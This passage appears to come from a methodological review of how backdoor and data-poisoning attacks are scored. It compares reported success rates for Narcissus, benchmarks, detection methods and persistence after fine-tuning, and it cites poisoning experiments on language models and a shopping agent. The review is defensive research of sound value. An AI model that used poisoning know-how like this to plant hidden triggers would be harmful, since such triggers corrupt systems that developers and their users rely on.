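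Zeng and colleagues give one baseline per dataset (0.44% on CIFAR-10), although their table covers eight attacks with several different triggers. The baseline is especially important for their own attack, Narcissus, because its trigger is computed to resemble the target class and might mislead even an unpoisoned model.

Clean accuracy also needs a baseline. In the *Checkerboard* experiments, unpoisoned CIFAR-10 models averaged 94.14% accuracy, while models trained with 20 Narcissus images averaged 95.25%. Twenty altered images are unlikely to have improved the models, so differences of about one point can evidently arise from ordinary variation in training. A small drop in clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an attack did any damage.

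Clean accuracy also doesn't show which wrong labels a model assigns. A false activation occurs when the model produces the attacker's output for an input without the trigger. Suppose a model is 94% accurate on every class of CIFAR-10, so it misclassifies 540 of the 9,000 test images outside the target class. If it spreads these errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, 60 images receive the target label, a false-activation rate of 0.7%. If all 540 receive the target label, the rate is 6%, but clean accuracy is still 94%. In the language-model experiments of Muhamed and colleagues, the false-activation rate stayed below 5% for every method and backdoor.

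For clean-label attacks, Zeng and colleagues recommend a third score, accuracy on clean images of the target class, which can reveal damage that doesn't show in the overall average. This score is unreliable when the class has few test images. Tiny-ImageNet has only 50 per class, so each image changes the score by two percentage points. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 points, so a test could easily miss a real drop of five points. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images per class and an accuracy of about 94%, the standard error is only 0.8 points.

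### Three scores for Narcissus

Three papers have tested Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with about the same number of poisoned images. All three used ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, as the victim model.

| | Zeng and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, *Checkerboard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 97.36% | 56.16% | 0.53% |
| Altered images | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Pixel limit in training | 16/255 | Unmodified attack | 10/255 |
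| Trigger strength at test time | 48/255 | Unmodified attack | 10/255 |
| Target class | Bird | Airplane in their other CIFAR-10 tests | Airplane |
| Runs averaged | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The gap between the first two scores is surprising, because Nguyen and colleagues describe their version as the unmodified original attack. The choice of images may explain part of the gap, since the attack did far better with hard images than with easy ones, and two random draws of 25 could differ in difficulty. But luck in the draw probably doesn't explain all of it, because even with hard images the attack scored 89.65%, lower than with the random images Zeng and colleagues used.

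Another possible cause is the surrogate model the attacker uses to compute the trigger. Zeng and colleagues tried 20 combinations of two settings, one for training the surrogate and one for computing the trigger. The ASR ranged from 70.63% to 97.36% and averaged 86.7%, and they used the best combination for the rest of the paper. Another team whose surrogate turned out slightly differently could easily get a lower score. The highest of 20 noisy results also tends to overstate how well that combination would do in a new test.

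The setup for the third score differs from the setup for the first in at least five ways. Yang and colleagues used fewer images, a fainter trigger in training, no extra trigger strength at test time, a different target class and half as many passes through the data when training the victim. They partly tested one of these differences by making the trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time, but the ASR rose only to 0.97%.

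The fainter trigger can't be the whole explanation either. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues limited the training trigger to 2/255 and still measured an ASR of 30.6%. Even if they tripled that trigger at test time, it reached only 6/255, less than the 10/255 that Yang and colleagues used. The remaining possible explanations are the five missing images, the target class, the victim's training and differences in how the two teams built the attack. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so their effects can't be separated.

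*Checkerboard* also lists an ASR of 50.1% for Narcissus with 500 images, in a comparison that uses each attack's published settings. This is about half the original score, with 20 times as many images. However, the figures for three other attacks in the comparison (23.12%, 61.3% and 93.1%) match, to the nearest percentage point, those that Yu and colleagues had reported for 500 images. If the Narcissus figure also comes from their work, the pixel limit may have applied to the test images too, which would rule out tripling the trigger.

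The 0.53% is useful evidence of how Narcissus compares with other attacks under one strict set of rules, while the 97.36% measures how well it works under conditions its designers chose. Readers can infer little from either figure about how well the attack works under the other conditions.

### Variation between runs

The standard error of an ASR measured on one trained model covers only the choice of test images. If the model has an ASR of 97% on 9,000 images, the standard error is only about 0.2 percentage points, but another training run on the same data could produce a model that responds to the trigger at a very different rate. Pallakonda and colleagues, for example, found ASRs from 23% to 99.7% in four runs on identical data.

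In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) ran 100 trials of each attack. For each trial, they randomly chose one of ten trained models, a test image, a class to poison and the images to alter. In a setting close to the original paper's, Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack succeeded in 86% of trials, with an error margin of 3.47 percentage points. Hidden Trigger, the attack by Saha and colleagues, succeeded in 69%, with an error margin of 4.62 points.

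These margins are the standard errors for 100 trials that each either succeed or fail. For Hidden Trigger, the formula is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 100), which gives 4.6 points. Even after 100 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 78%. Most of the attack papers average three to five runs. Zeng and colleagues gave a margin of 8.12 points over three runs for the 30.6% ASR of their faintest trigger.

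The training procedure can make an even larger difference. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data, the ASR of their selected poison sets fell to 0% with full-batch training but reached as high as 71% with small batches. The 71% is the highest of five runs with different random seeds, so it doesn't show that the attack usually survives. Still, the 0% was partly a result of full-batch training, and a developer who tested only that way would have wrongly concluded that doubling the clean data removes the backdoor.

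### What benchmarks standardise

Benchmarks try to make scores comparable by testing every attack under the same conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues first showed why this is necessary, by recreating each attack's original experiment and then changing one part at a time:

- **Training method.** Two targeted poisoning attacks had success rates of 92% and 88% in their original settings. When the victim used stochastic gradient descent and random flips and crops of the training images, both standard practice, the rates fell to 51% and 19%.
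- **Architecture.** Hidden Trigger's success rate fell from 69% to 18% when the victim used ResNet-18 instead of a variant of an older network.
- **Pixel limit.** Every attack became weaker under a limit of 8/255. Without a tight limit, some supposedly clean-label attacks produced images with obvious noise or distortion, including a cat that was no longer recognisable.
- **Dataset size.** Success could change with the size of the dataset even when the poisoned share stayed the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the share of poisoned data, the usual measure of an attacker's budget, is a poor basis for comparing papers.

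Their benchmark therefore uses modern architectures, small pixel changes and randomly sampled trials. Some victims train a model from scratch, while others adapt an existing model that the attacker may or may not know. One set of rules can still favour some attacks over others. For example, a tight pixel limit handicaps an attack designed around a visible patch.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests 12 attacks against 16 defences with five poisoning rates, four architectures and four datasets. It reports 11,492 evaluations, about three quarters of the 15,360 possible combinations. It also provides shared code and one procedure for preparing data, running attacks, applying defences and measuring results. This removes many of the differences that make the three Narcissus scores hard to compare.

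*BackdoorBench* leaves out attacks that are hard to reproduce, including those that have many settings or whose results vary randomly under the same settings. This makes the benchmark more dependable, but it may also understate how much results vary across the field. Of the 16 attacks it implements, only four keep the correct labels, and Narcissus is not among them. Another seven assume the attacker controls training, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of attacks where the attacker only supplies data.

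### Whether anyone would notice

Neither ASR nor clean accuracy measures how easily a defender could find the attack. The original Narcissus trigger contains a lot of unusual fine detail, and in a test by Zeng and colleagues, a detector that looks for such detail flagged every image with the trigger. So an attack can have an ASR of over 97% and still fail against a system that screens its inputs.

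A trigger that people can't see may also stand out in other ways. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, measured how unusual poisoned images look inside the model. They used mutual information, written I(A;B), which expresses how much one quantity reveals about another. Let X be the images, T the output of the model's last hidden layer and P the model's predictions. Their stealth score is

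score = average of ½ (|ΔI(X;T)| + |ΔI(T;P)|)

where each Δ is the difference between the target class and the average of the other classes, after rescaling. The average covers several stages of training, and a lower score means a stealthier attack.

Liu and colleagues compared six attacks on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of house numbers. The visible BadNets patch generally had the best score or close to it, ahead of attacks that blend or warp images, which people find much harder to notice. They explain that the model learns the patch quickly but also keeps information about the rest of the picture, so it processes poisoned images much like clean ones.

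The stealth score is less suitable for predicting whether a defender would notice an attack. It averages results for the clean images with the target label, the poisoned ones, and both together, but a defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned can observe only the combined group. When Liu and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate from 10% to 1%, I(X;T) for the combined group was almost the same as for other classes, yet the stealth scores of the blended and warped triggers got worse.

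A developer who receives a finished model faces a more basic problem. Anyone with test data can measure clean accuracy, but measuring ASR requires the trigger, which only the attacker has. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, look for evidence in the model's parameters instead. For each class, the auditor trains a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter, that pushes the model towards that class. If W stands for the original weights and ΔW for the change that the adapter makes, the auditor calculates

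energy = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

alignment = cosine of the angle between W and ΔW

A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the target class, so pushing the model towards that class should take only a small change (low energy) in a direction that the existing weights support (high alignment). The auditor puts both measures on a common scale, subtracts energy from alignment and suspects the class with the highest result.

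Arazzi and Nocera ran this test once with clean images and once with images synthesised from the model itself. Both versions gave the same class for 69.7% of 89 backdoored models, and that class was the true target in 98.4% of those cases. When the results differed, the auditor kept about two candidate classes, which included the target 63.0% of the time. However, the attacks used false labels and poisoned 20% of the training data. That is hundreds of times the share poisoned in the CIFAR-10 attacks with 20 or 25 images, so the results don't show whether the method would detect those smaller attacks.

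Scores for defences can also mislead if they leave out side effects. An evaluation of a detector should report both the share of poisoned samples it finds and the share of clean samples it wrongly flags. When Yang and colleagues tested a detector on CIFAR-10 data with checkerboard poison, it flagged 5% of the poisoned images and 73.84% of the clean ones. They tried 19 defences and report that none consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy or other usefulness. Strong blurring did reduce the ASR of the original trigger to almost zero on CIFAR-10. Such results apply only to the version of the attack tested, since an attacker who knows about a defence may change the trigger.

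### Later training and other poison sets

Researchers usually measure ASR as soon as training ends, but developers often train a model further before using it, and a backdoor with a high initial ASR may not survive that. In the experiments of Wang, Li and Wong, fine-tuning on clean data largely removed six backdoors that had worked well at first. Zeng and colleagues tested Narcissus on a poisoned model with an ASR of 97.10%. After they removed neurons that were inactive on clean images and fine-tuned the rest on clean data, the ASR was still between 90.8% and 96.5%, depending on the settings. Stronger fine-tuning ruined the model's clean accuracy. The two papers used different fine-tuning methods, so they don't show that Narcissus is more persistent than the other six backdoors.

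An ASR also normally describes one poison set or an average over a few random ones. If R(S) is the ASR for a poison set S, the usual score estimates

average ASR = mean of R(S) over randomly chosen sets S

whereas a developer worried about a capable attacker needs

worst-case ASR = maximum of R(S) over all sets S that the attacker could choose

These can differ widely, as the 3% to 80% range for language models suggests. In a shopping-agent experiment, Muhamed and colleagues tested 750 random poison sets, each with two poisoned shopping sessions. The average ASR was 8.5% and the median was 0%, but about one set in 20 had an ASR of 66% or more, and the best reached 84%.

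Reporting the highest result instead of the average doesn't fully solve the problem, because the maximum tends to rise with the number of sets tested. The best result from 750 sets can't be compared directly with the best from ten. The highest measured ASR is also only a lower limit on the worst case. The shopping agent had 19,900 possible pairs of poisoned sessions, and Muhamed and colleagues found one with an ASR of 91% after learning from the 750 random pairs.
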